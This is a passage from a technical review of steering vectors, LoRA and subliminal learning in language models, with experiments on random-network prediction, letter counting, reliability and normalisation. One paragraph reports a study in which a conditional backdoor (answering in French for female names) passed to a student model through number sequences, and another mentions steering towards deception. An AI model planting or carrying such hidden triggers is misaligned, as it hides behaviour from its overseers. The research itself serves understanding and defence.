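
where G measures how strongly a shift in each direction changes the probabilities of the next token. The first training step is along Gv. Its dot product with v is vᵀGv, which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's vector whenever v affects the numbers at all. But Gv can point some way off. If G multiplies one coordinate by 9 and leaves the other as it is, then v = (1, 1) gives a step along (9, 1), with a cosine of 0.78. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which treats the process as recovering a known vector from noisy data, reports that correcting for this distortion brings the recovered direction much closer to the true one.

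The account also predicts which traits students learn. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned to prefer the ones that a vector could make Qwen prefer (a correlation of 0.75). They learned no preference for four animals for which steering never worked. Students also picked up random vectors, but these had no recognisable trait.

Whether the student acquires the preference depends on how it is trained. Full fine-tuning didn't pass the preference on in any of three models. Plain gradient descent also failed to pass it on, although the loss fell about as low as with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately. Without that scaling, a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients outweigh the small, consistent push along v. Imitation therefore doesn't always produce a constant shift, though training LoRA with Adam, a common method, tends to.

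A student model can also learn conditional behaviours from a teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contains a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. This behaviour is more complex than a simple preference, but it is consistent with the steering-vector account because one vector can implement a backdoor. In another version of the experiment, the teacher got the backdoor from a steering vector.

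### Elicitation or a new computation

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills that their vectors brought out. They acknowledge that this assumes a steering vector can only amplify what a network already contains. That assumption needs separate evidence when vectors are added at every layer, because Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of a network with random weights, and it still learned to classify images.

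Constant vectors added in several layers can change the output by different amounts for different inputs, because their combined effect isn't always a single constant. For example, if two layers each compute h + ReLU(h), where h is a single number, an input of 2 becomes 4 and then 8, and an input of −2 stays at −2. If we add 1 before the first layer and subtract 1 before the second, 2 becomes 3, 6, 5 and finally 10, while −2 becomes −1, −1, −2 and finally −2. The two vectors sum to zero, but they increase the first output by 2 and leave the second unchanged.

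The same thing happens in real models. Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer of Qwen and tracked the resulting shift in activations through later layers. One layer later, the shifts at different tokens still pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.8 to their average. In later layers, their directions varied more, though the cosine stayed above 0.3. A second vector at the next layer is then added to activations that the first has changed differently for different tokens.

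Evidence for elicitation therefore has to come from something other than the edit being a constant vector. One sign is that the original model can already do the task under other conditions, such as when "To" is added to the prompt. Meral and colleagues also selected image prompts that the original model had failed on three attempts. It succeeded on a fourth attempt 14.9% of the time, so the ability was present but unreliable. On these prompts, the trained vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

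Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Their edit is a tiny LoRA, so the shift it produces can depend on the input, unlike a constant vector's. But 26 bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so most of the method must have been in the frozen weights. Training on written solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, which fits the difference that Venhoff and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and imitation.

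A new skill should also work on inputs outside the training data. Vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K beat full fine-tuning on MATH in three of four models. We would expect this if the vectors had brought out a general habit of working through problems. But a vector that Dubiński and colleagues trained to predict the outputs of a random network did much worse on inputs outside the training range.

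Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to a direction that already exists in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model fine-tuned from it reliably caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model did not. A vector extracted from the reasoning model also failed to make the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, but its later layers responded by backtracking only after fine-tuning.

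## Skills the base model lacks

If a vector improves performance on a task the model could already partly do, it may only be eliciting a skill the model already had. A test for new skills needs a task that can't have appeared in the model's training text. Dubiński and colleagues built one by generating a small neural network with random weights and asking a language model to predict its outputs.

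### Predicting a random network

The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, divides them by 50 and passes them through two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It has 420 weights and biases, including those in the output layer. Dubiński and colleagues rescaled the four outputs and rounded them to whole numbers. In one example, the inputs are −4, −16, −3 and 25, and the correct outputs are 5, 6, −3 and 3. The researchers made 50,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing. The language model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters.

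Their score was R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for one that always predicts the average correct output, and negative for anything worse.

A rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices scored 0.92. A single steering vector, trained on the same task and added after the MLP in layer 14 at the last token of the prompt, scored 0.39. The best linear formula, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, scored 0.27.

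The untrained model answered only 3 of the 3,000 questions in the right format, four whole numbers. That figure exaggerates how much it had to learn, because the format is easy to teach. Prompts that explained the format and included up to 128 worked examples gave better evidence that the skill was missing. Even with 128 examples, the model's average error was 5.59, slightly worse than the 5.46 from always giving the average output.

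The vector's score of 0.39 is low, but with the vector added, the frozen layers fitted the function better than the linear formula did, even though they had never learned it. As with the trained biases of Williams and colleagues, an edit can approximate a new function by selecting and combining features that the frozen weights already compute, though here the approximation is poor.

### The same numbers in a different form

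Dubiński and colleagues then made two new versions of the test inputs, one with 0.5 added to every number and one with the original numbers written as English words.

They also tested a "student" of the kind used in research on subliminal learning, which never saw the task. It learned to imitate the LoRA-trained model's next-token probabilities while that model continued lists of words and answered general questions. Before training, they removed digits, number words and anything else that might reveal the task. These are the R² scores:

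| Inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | LoRA trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

Inputs are divided by 50 before they reach the random network, so adding 0.5 changes each one by only 0.01 and the right answers should hardly change. A model that ignored the ".5" would probably score about as well as before. The vector's score therefore fell from 0.39 to 0.11 mostly because the input was written in a new way, not because it came from an unfamiliar part of the function. Training fitted the vector to the activations that whole numbers produce, and decimals or words produce different ones. The LoRA had the same problem to a lesser degree.

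On the inputs with 0.5 added, the student kept 76% of its score, the same share as the LoRA it had learned from, while the vector kept 28%. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that the student learned something a single-layer vector doesn't reproduce, which is evidence against the steering-vector account of subliminal learning for this task.

The training may explain part of the gap, though. The vector was trained on the same 48,000 examples 16 times, all in one prompt format. The student was never trained on that format, so it could not have specialised in it. The comparison also uses only one random network, the one of three on which a student did best. On the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, below the linear formulas.

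### Counting letters

For the second task, Dubiński and colleagues gave the same language model 11 to 13 dictionary words and asked how many times a certain letter appeared in them. The answers ranged from 0 to 10, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The untrained model scored 27.3%, so it already had some of this skill.

A LoRA on all linear layers raised the score to 97.6%, and one on the attention matrices alone raised it to 95.2%. The best vector, in layer 25, reached 48.8%. Students trained only on these two models' answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1% and 59.8%. The best prompt instruction tested reached 29.8%.

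The vector may have improved the model's guesses more than its counting. If the untrained model tends to count one too few, for instance, a constant push towards higher answers would raise its accuracy without improving its counting. Overall accuracy would rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened. The researchers also appear to have chosen the vector's training settings using the same 3,300 questions that produced the final score, which would inflate that score slightly.

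With the vector added, the model got no questions right when the answer was between 11 and 15. The untrained model got only 0.1% of them right, so the vector neither destroyed a skill nor extended one. The vector was trained only on answers up to 10, so it may have taught the model never to give a higher one. The better student got 11.1% right, although its teacher had also been trained only on answers up to 10.

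### What else differed between the vector and the LoRA

The LoRA could change the model's attention at every token. The vector entered at the last token of the prompt, after the four numbers or the list of words, so it couldn't change how the model processed those earlier tokens, only what the model did with the results.

The vector was also added at only one layer. For mathematical reasoning, Sinii and colleagues found that no single-layer vector performed as well as vectors at all layers when the model sampled its words, though several did when it always chose the most probable word. But the models in that study could already do much of the mathematics. Using only one layer might be a greater limitation on a task that needs several new steps.

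The edits also differed in size. The vector has 2,048 numbers, whereas a rank-32 LoRA needs 131,072 for a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, and the LoRA used here changed matrices throughout the model. The vector can only shift an activation, so its numbers can't serve as the weights of a new network, even though they outnumber the random network's 420 parameters.

We therefore can't tell from these experiments which difference caused the vector's low score. They lacked two controls that would help, vectors at many layers and a rank-one LoRA. Petrov and colleagues did match the LoRA's size to the prefix's in their counting experiment, and the LoRA did better, but they used only a tiny model.

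### Vectors in every layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, remove two of these restrictions. They train one vector per layer and add it to that layer's output at every token. Over 18 models and 17 standard tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying news articles, average accuracy was 74.6% with the vectors, 74.5% with a rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% without training.

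They take this as evidence that the models already had the skills, and they say that a vector has brought out an existing capacity if it works on inputs not seen in training. By that definition, a vector could never add a skill, because any success on new inputs would count as proof that the model already had it. The definition would imply, for example, that Qwen already contained part of a random network before anyone had generated that network.

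Another of their experiments avoids this circularity by measuring what the model represents before any training. They made lists of up to 12 invented words and used a rule to assign each list one of three answers. They fitted a linear classifier to the untrained model's activations to see whether these contained the answer, then trained vectors on 10,000 lists and tested them on lists of new words. The table gives the range of accuracies over four models, where guessing would give 0.33.

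| What determines the answer | Classifier on untrained model | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, through an arbitrary table | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of words, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Number of words, through an arbitrary table | 0.87–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Number of letters, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.31–0.35 |
| Number of vowels, remainder after dividing by 3 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.36–0.40 |
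| Nothing (random answers) | 0.33–0.35 | 0.33–0.38 |

The vectors learned exactly the rules whose answers the classifier could already find. On the vowel-counting rule, rank-64 LoRAs scored 0.55 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.52 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while the vectors scored 0.37 and 0.36. These vectors acted at every layer and token, so their placement can't explain their failure. But the LoRAs were also far from solving the task, so this is only modest evidence that weight edits have an advantage.

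The remainder task also hides partial progress. Suppose a model's count is equally likely to be one too low, exactly right or one too high. It gives the exact count a third of the time, far better than guessing among 11 possible counts. But the three answers have different remainders after division by 3, so the model scores at chance on the remainder task. A vector could therefore improve rough counting, as the vector of Dubiński and colleagues may have done, without improving the score on this task.

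### New information without a new procedure

A vector can store information that the base model lacks. Gröger and colleagues made tables that paired keys with arbitrary words, and trained vectors to make the model return the right word for each key. The model got 99 entries right with a table of 100, 216 with a table of 300, but only 115 with a table of 500. With a rank-one LoRA instead of a vector, it got 95% of the 500 right.

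They then separated the act of looking up an entry from the table's contents. They averaged 24 sets of vectors, each trained on a different table with the same keys, so that the contents would largely cancel. With only this average added, the model behaved as if it were looking up an entry but invented the entry 98% of the time. Next, they kept the average in place and trained more vectors on a new table. These did nothing useful alone, but together with the average they made the model return the table's real entries. Swapping in the vectors for another table made it return that table's entries 99% of the time.

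The vectors supplied the words in these tables, and the frozen layers matched each key to its entry. The claim that steering can only amplify what a network already contains is therefore too strong. Training on 8 of the 26 keys taught the model nothing about the other 18. A LoRA did no better on those, because the entries were arbitrary and could not be inferred from the training data.

### The same edit on an earlier version of the model

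Gröger and colleagues tested whether the base model matters by keeping the edit the same and changing the model. They used two copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had saved during training and published. With 160 training questions per script, they tried to make each copy answer in each of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. An attempt counted as a success if the script appeared in most of the answers to 40 new questions.

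In a copy of the model trained on 9 billion tokens of text, a LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts, while vectors in every layer succeeded with only 7 or 8. In a later copy, trained on 105 billion tokens, the LoRA succeeded with all 42 and the vectors with 38 to 41. The LoRA also worked differently in the two copies. When the researchers replaced its shifts with their averages, it succeeded with no scripts in the earlier copy but with 37 to 40 in the later one.

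So whether a constant vector works depends on what the model has already learned. But a vector's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A LoRA can't learn Thai from 160 answers, so the earlier copy may already have known some Thai that only an input-dependent edit could make it use. Or the LoRA may have taught it fragments of Thai text, which were enough to pass a test that checked only for Thai script.

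### A skill that no sequence of examples can select

Vectors at the input have limits as well. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the text, in small networks that predict coin flips. The networks had learned from coins with every possible bias, all equally likely. After h heads in n flips of such a coin, the best estimate of the chance of another head is

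(h + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose the new task uses only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is then 76% after two heads in a row and 80% after ten. The formula gives 75% and 92%. Putting five heads and five tails in the prompt changes its predictions to 57% and 73%, which makes the first one much worse. No set of earlier flips makes both predictions correct, because the formula doesn't restrict the coin to two possible biases.

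This argument doesn't fully cover soft prompts, because they can contain vectors that correspond to no actual coin flip. In the experiments, soft prompts improved predictions for a mixture of two coins but fell short of the best possible score. They also worked on untrained transformers, which had no learned skill to elicit, but did very little for an untrained LSTM, an older type of network.

### What a fair test would hold equal

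A fair comparison on the random network would begin by changing only whether the edit depends on the input. At layer 14, the constant vector could compete with a rank-one activation edit at the same token:

h becomes h + p(q·h)

The rank-one edit has 4,096 parameters, 2,048 each in p and q, which is the same total as two constant vectors at different layers. If the rank-one edit clearly outperformed them, neither its parameter count nor its position would explain the difference. The researchers could then extend both kinds of edit to every token and every layer.

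A rank-one LoRA in every matrix matches the vectors less closely in size. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B, it had over 25 times as many trained parameters as the vectors. Its success in storing 500 table entries could therefore be due to its size as well as its form.

Each method also needs its own tuning. In their experiments, the best learning rate for the vectors varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks, compared with 50 for the rank-8 LoRA. The amount of training matters too. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it scored 71.8% on the standard tasks, below both the vectors and the LoRA. It ran for 500 steps, and more training might have reversed the order. In one experiment, the vectors failed to learn the remainder of a word count, but they learned it well when trained on 10,000 lists of invented words. Each edit should therefore be trained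 on the same examples until its score on separate validation questions stops improving.

The test inputs should separate new values from new formats. One could leave out all training examples whose first number is between 10 and 20, then test on those examples, written in the usual format. An edit that had learned the function should do well on them. Decimals and spelled-out numbers could remain as a separate test of reading new formats. The comparison should cover several random networks.

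It would also help to fit a linear map from the untrained model's activations to the random network's outputs, much as Gröger and colleagues did for their rules. If this map scored about 0.39, the vector might do little more than read out features the model computes without it. A much lower score would suggest the vector had made the later layers combine those features in a new way.

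## Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Steering can also be unreliable on tasks the model can already do. A vector may make the intended answer more likely on average but have little effect on many questions and make that answer less likely on others.

### Pushes in the wrong direction

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept being corrected. For each behaviour, they built a vector with the method of Panickssery and colleagues and added it at the last token of the prompt.

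They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They calculated this at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A slope of 2 means each unit of strength adds 2 to the difference. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

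The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of them were negative. In some cases the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero. The average slope can still be positive when many questions have negative slopes. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1.

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. The training data had equal numbers of "A" and "B" as the intended answer, and of "Yes" and "No" where those were the options, but many vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or word. They worked better with B on one set of questions about accepting correction, and with A on one about self-awareness. This bias explained a large share of the variation for some behaviours, but for many others most of the variation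 remained unexplained.

If a constant vector only added fixed amounts to the final token scores, it would favour the same letter on every question, which would be right on only half of them. To favour the behaviour itself, later layers have to combine the vector with information about which letter stands for the behaviour on each question. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the intended answer's lead through this combination, but also adds 0.8 to the lead of "A" over "B" on every question. Its total effect is then +1.3 when the intended answer is A and −0.3 when it is B. This would produce two clusters, one of them negative, like those that Tan and colleagues observed, although they didn't test this explanation.

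Tan and colleagues tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompt changed. The new prompts told the model to show the behaviour or to avoid it, in the system message or at the start of the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but the average effect was smaller. The vectors also tended to transfer less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them, though this relationship was weak. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for steering, because people want to use it to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

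### Agreement among the training examples

The ranking of behaviours by slope was similar in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that something about the behaviours or their data determines how well they steer. Braun (2025), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for this factor in the activations used to build the vectors. The experiments covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. The vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

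Braun calculated the cosine similarity between the steering vector, which is the average difference in activation across training pairs, and each pair's own difference. Behaviours with higher cosine similarity had larger steering effects and fewer cases where the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Both correlations were statistically significant.

Separation between the two classes of activation was the other predictor. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and calculated

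d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

If the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and with normal distributions about 31% of the negative activations already lie on the positive side of the midpoint. Higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer pushes in the wrong direction.

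For the behaviours that steered best, an individual difference between the two answers' activations was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. For those that steered worst, it was more than four times as long. These lengths put a rough upper limit on the constant share defined earlier, which is the squared length of the average difference divided by the average squared length. The vector accounts for at most about 25% (1/2²) of the squared difference for the behaviours that steered best, and at most about 6% (1/4²) for those that steered worst.

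Braun's hypothesis is that the change needed to turn a negative activation into a positive one often differs between inputs, so adding a constant vector is too simple an approximation. On this account, steering fails mainly because these changes point in different directions. Their directions agreed less for behaviours that steered badly than for those that steered well, while their lengths, relative to the average, varied about as much for both. Adjusting only the strength of one vector would then leave most of the problem unsolved.

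However, the differences can vary in ways unrelated to the behaviour. For example, the training differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an average of (1, 0) and a constant share of one half. If the second coordinate only records whether the answer was A or B, a constant shift of (1, 0) could still produce the behaviour perfectly. With Braun's standard prompts, every training difference compares one answer token with its opposite, either "A" with "B" or "Yes" with "No", so each probably contains a component that only records which token was the answer.

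Braun's experiments with other training prompts are another reason to doubt that low agreement causes unreliable steering. Braun tried six variants that used instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, worked examples, or both, and some left out the answer. Instructions without an answer made the differences agree so well that vectors built from ten pairs mostly had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. But no variant was clearly more reliable than the others. Steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the prompt type. Perhaps the differences agreed only because every pair contrasted similar instructions. Braun acknowledges that the correlations don't establish a cause, and that testing every vector on standard prompts may have favoured the standard vectors.

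The seven vectors for a behaviour pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between prompt types. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours, which is why Braun attributes unreliability to the way the model represents a behaviour rather than to the training prompts. But their effects on individual questions were much less similar. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across questions was negative, so one vector tended to work better on questions where the other worked worse. A push in the wrong direction can therefore depend on the vector as well as the question, and another constant vector for the same behaviour might avoid it.

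### What the later layers do with the vector

Braun found directions that completely separated the two classes even for behaviours on which steering worked badly. Some direction almost always separates 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, so this result is not very informative. A direction can also separate classes of activations without affecting the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained classifiers that were more than 93% accurate in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet adding vectors in early layers had no effect on the answers.

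To measure how directly the answer can be decoded from an intermediate state, Billa applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state at each layer. Billa then calculated how often the correct token got the highest score, and called this fraction linear accessibility.

Billa's main test used 24 pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each pair, the vector was the model's average state on prompts with the first answer minus its average state on prompts with the second. Billa added this vector to the model's state on prompts with the second answer and measured how much the probability of the first answer rose. The probability rose more for pairs with higher peak accessibility across the layers, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

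Some of this correlation comes from pairs with accessibility near zero, where steering had almost no effect. Without pairs below 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Across a more varied collection of tasks, with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from chance.

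When a vector is added in a late layer, multiplying it by the output matrix gives roughly the change in each token's score. In Gemma, the target of the continents vector ranked third by this measure among about 256,000 tokens. The target of the vector for even and odd numbers ranked around 15,000th, and adding that vector raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point, despite an accessibility of 0.27. Making this vector stronger would raise the scores of thousands of other tokens more than the target's. But it was about an eighth as long as the continents vector, and Billa added both at their original lengths, so part of the difference in effect may come from length.

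Billa distinguishes three cases:

- If even a trained nonlinear classifier can't recover the answer from the state, no steering method can work.
- If the classifier can recover it but the output matrix can't, the answer is present, but steering needs a nonlinear method.
- If the output matrix can read the answer, a difference of averages works.

These rules are too general, because the experiments always pushed the model towards one particular word. A vector that selects an operation for later layers to carry out needn't directly favour the answer. For example, Todd and colleagues' French function vector made the model translate, even though it mainly raised the scores of nonsense tokens.

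Billa also grouped the failed prompts, those on which the model's most probable token wasn't the intended one. The percentages are ranges over three tasks.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | What characterises it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation lies on the opposite side along the steering direction |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | The activation looks like a successful one, and the right token ranks second to fifth |
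| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random changes to the activation change the output a lot |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Random changes have very little effect, and little of the concept is present |

The groups overlap somewhat, so the percentages are approximate. "Wrong direction" here describes where an activation lies, whereas Tan and colleagues measured which way the answer moved. Billa interprets "wrong direction" to mean that the model doesn't know the answer, but an activation on the opposite side may just need a larger push. A slightly larger push might also turn the near misses in the second row into successes. It would probably make the output less predictable in the chaotic group, for which Billa recommends trying a neighbouring layer.

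### The same push from different starting points

Measuring success by probability introduces variation of its own. If the intended answer has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the logit difference when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a vector adds exactly 2 to the log-odds on every input:

| Starting log-odds | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
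| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The push is the same on all three inputs, but it changes the preferred answer only on the first. An input that starts at −6 needs a push of 7.5 to reach a probability of 0.82. The difference in starting points can't explain the variation that Tan and colleagues and Braun found, because they measured logit differences. It also can't explain why a vector sometimes pushes the wrong way, since a positive push never lowers the probability.

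One of Billa's explanations also looks doubtful when the effect is measured in log-odds. Billa attributes the weak effect for the pair "he" and "she" to a starting probability of about 0.4, which supposedly left little room for improvement. But adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.4 to 0.83, so 0.4 is close to the starting probability where steering should have the most effect. Billa's paper also gives the gain as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another, so it isn't certain that steering failed for this pair.

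### Behaviours that need different content for each question

Multiple-choice questions and one-word answers are poor tests of behaviours that show only in longer text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples and compared its effect with that of an instruction in the prompt. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

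| Type of behaviour | Steering vector | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but struggles to inject knowledge. But the model scored 89.1 when the prompt asked it to speak as a public figure, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the vector failed to elicit it. This may be because answering as Marie Curie requires different facts for different questions, whereas sounding extraverted may require much the same adjustment every time. The limit may apply to vectors made by averaging answers in character. It can't apply to all constant vectors, because function vectors can make a model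 look up a different capital for each country.

The order in the table may also depend on the steering strengths. For most behaviours, the ratings rose with strength up to a point and then fell as the answers became incoherent. Bas and Novak also describe the best score each type reached at any strength. By that measure, character types are among the highest and personality traits are lower, which is the reverse of their order in the table. Results could also vary widely within a type. Among formatting rules, double spacing was easy to steer, but steering the model to write in capital letters often worked worse than instructing it to.

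Across the 50 behaviours, the gap between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well the vector worked (a correlation of −0.045). Bas and Novak measured only the size of the gap, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Braun's result for d′, which divides the gap by the spread within each class. Two classes with distant means can still overlap if both are widely spread.

### Changing the strength or the direction

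If a vector has the right effect on every input but some inputs need more of it, varying its strength by input is enough. The simplest case is low starting log-odds, where one question needs a push of 2 and another needs 7.5. A constant push of 7.5 would change both answers, but it is far more than the first question needs and is more likely to damage the rest of the output. The strength can also be zero on inputs that the edit should leave alone. A rank-one edit can vary the strength this way if some direction in the activation indicates how much each input needs.

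In the earlier example, a different constant vector is enough to correct the wrong-way push. The original vector had an effect of −0.3 when the intended answer was B, made up of −0.8 from the preference for a letter and +0.5 from the behaviour. Removing the letter component from the vector leaves +0.5 on every question. Reversing the vector on the affected inputs would instead give +0.3, with +0.8 from the letter preference and −0.5 from the behaviour. The model would choose the right letter more often, but in ordinary text, with no letters to choose from, the vector would only push it away from the behaviour.

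Changing a vector's strength doesn't help if the vector has no effect on the intended answer, and it helps only partly if different inputs need different directions. Suppose one input needs the shift (1, 0) and another needs (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the best multiple of it leaves half of the squared length of each required shift uncorrected. To correct both fully, the edit needs at least two directions and a way to choose between them, as in a rank-two edit.

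One way to get such an edit is to start from a more flexible classifier. If a linear classifier scores an activation as w·h, its score rises fastest along w, whatever h is, and this gives a steering vector. If the score also has a quadratic term, such as w·h + ½hᵀQh with a symmetric matrix Q, it rises fastest along

w + Qh

which points in different directions for different activations. *WAQS* (2026) uses quadratic classifiers for steering and shows that the resulting edit is still a matrix multiplication plus a constant. A developer can therefore build it into the model's weights.

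### Turning the same contrast into a weight edit

We can test how much it helps to let steering strength depend on the input by turning the difference that defines a steering vector into a weight edit. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this without training in *Steer2Edit*. They sort the model's answers by whether they show the behaviour, average each layer's outputs within each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then use the resulting vector to edit the output weights of individual attention heads and MLP neurons.

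Let v be the steering vector scaled to length one, and W the output weights of one head or neuron. The edit is

ΔW = λvkᵀ, with k = Wᵀv / |Wᵀv|

For an input h to this component, the edit adds λ(k·h)v. The gate k·h is proportional to v·Wh, which is how much the component already writes along v. Suppose a head writes 2 along v for one token and 0 for another. An edit that increases this contribution by half adds 1 for the first token and nothing for the second, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount for both.

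The number λ determines how much each component changes. Let g be the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input. Then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings that limit the size and number of the edits. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = 0.05 gets 0, and one with g = −0.3 gets −0.5. The method therefore strengthens components that favour the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it, and leaves alone those with little connection to it.

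Sun and colleagues tested the edits on making models safer, more truthful and briefer in their reasoning. At settings where the models did equally well on other tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. All the edits within an attention or MLP layer write along that layer's steering vector, so at that point they can only shift activations along that vector, by an amount that varies with the input. The results suggest that ordinary steering is limited partly by using the same strength for every input. But the method also selects particular heads and neurons throughout the model, and this selection could account for some or all of the gain.

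Meral and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison in image and video generators. They trained steering vectors and a LoRA with the same number of parameters, on the same samples and for the same number of updates. The LoRA had rank two in the image models and rank one in the video models, so it could vary the strength of its shifts with the input. They detected no advantage over the constant vectors. But the LoRA acted at a different place from the vectors, changing the output matrices of the attention layers. On the image rewards described earlier, the constant vectors had also recovered more than 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which left the LoRA little to improve. The same comparison would be more informative on a behaviour for which constant vectors do badly, such as speaking as a public figure.

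## Why strong steering damages general ability

If a steering vector is too weak to change a model's answer, the steering strength can be raised, but beyond some point the model starts to ignore instructions, make mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make, or write nonsense. This damage comes partly from the size of the shift and partly from applying it to text that didn't need it.

### Normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation

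The model rescales its activations before each layer, so a layer's input has roughly the same length regardless of the activation's length in the residual stream. If a steering vector v takes up most of that length, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the activation.

Suppose an activation x has length 10 and v is perpendicular to it. Leaving out the learned scales, normalisation divides x + v by its own length, with these results:

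| Length of v | Length of x + v | Part from x after normalisation | Part from v after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The shorter vector shrinks x by about a tenth, and the longer one by four fifths. With the longer vector, the information in x is still there, but training fitted the layer's weights to inputs in which x is five times larger.

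The effect on attention is larger, because a score multiplies a query by a key and normalisation shrinks both. With the longer vector, the term xᵢᵀMxⱼ falls to about 1/26 of its usual size. The earlier query scored token A at 2 and token B at 0, which put 88% of its attention on A. The longer vector reduces the gap between these scores to 0.08, so A gets only 52%. With the shorter vector, the gap is 1.6 and A still gets 83%. The vector v also adds a bonus to each key's score that is the same for every query. When v is five times as long as x, this bonus can easily outweigh what remains of the query's own term, so different queries end up attending to the same tokens.

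The skip connections keep x at full length in the stream, and later layers can add more to it. But the model normalises the stream again before it scores the next token. If x still made up only a fifth of the result, one token's 5-point lead over another would shrink to about 1 point, and the probability of choosing it over the other would fall from 99% to 73%.

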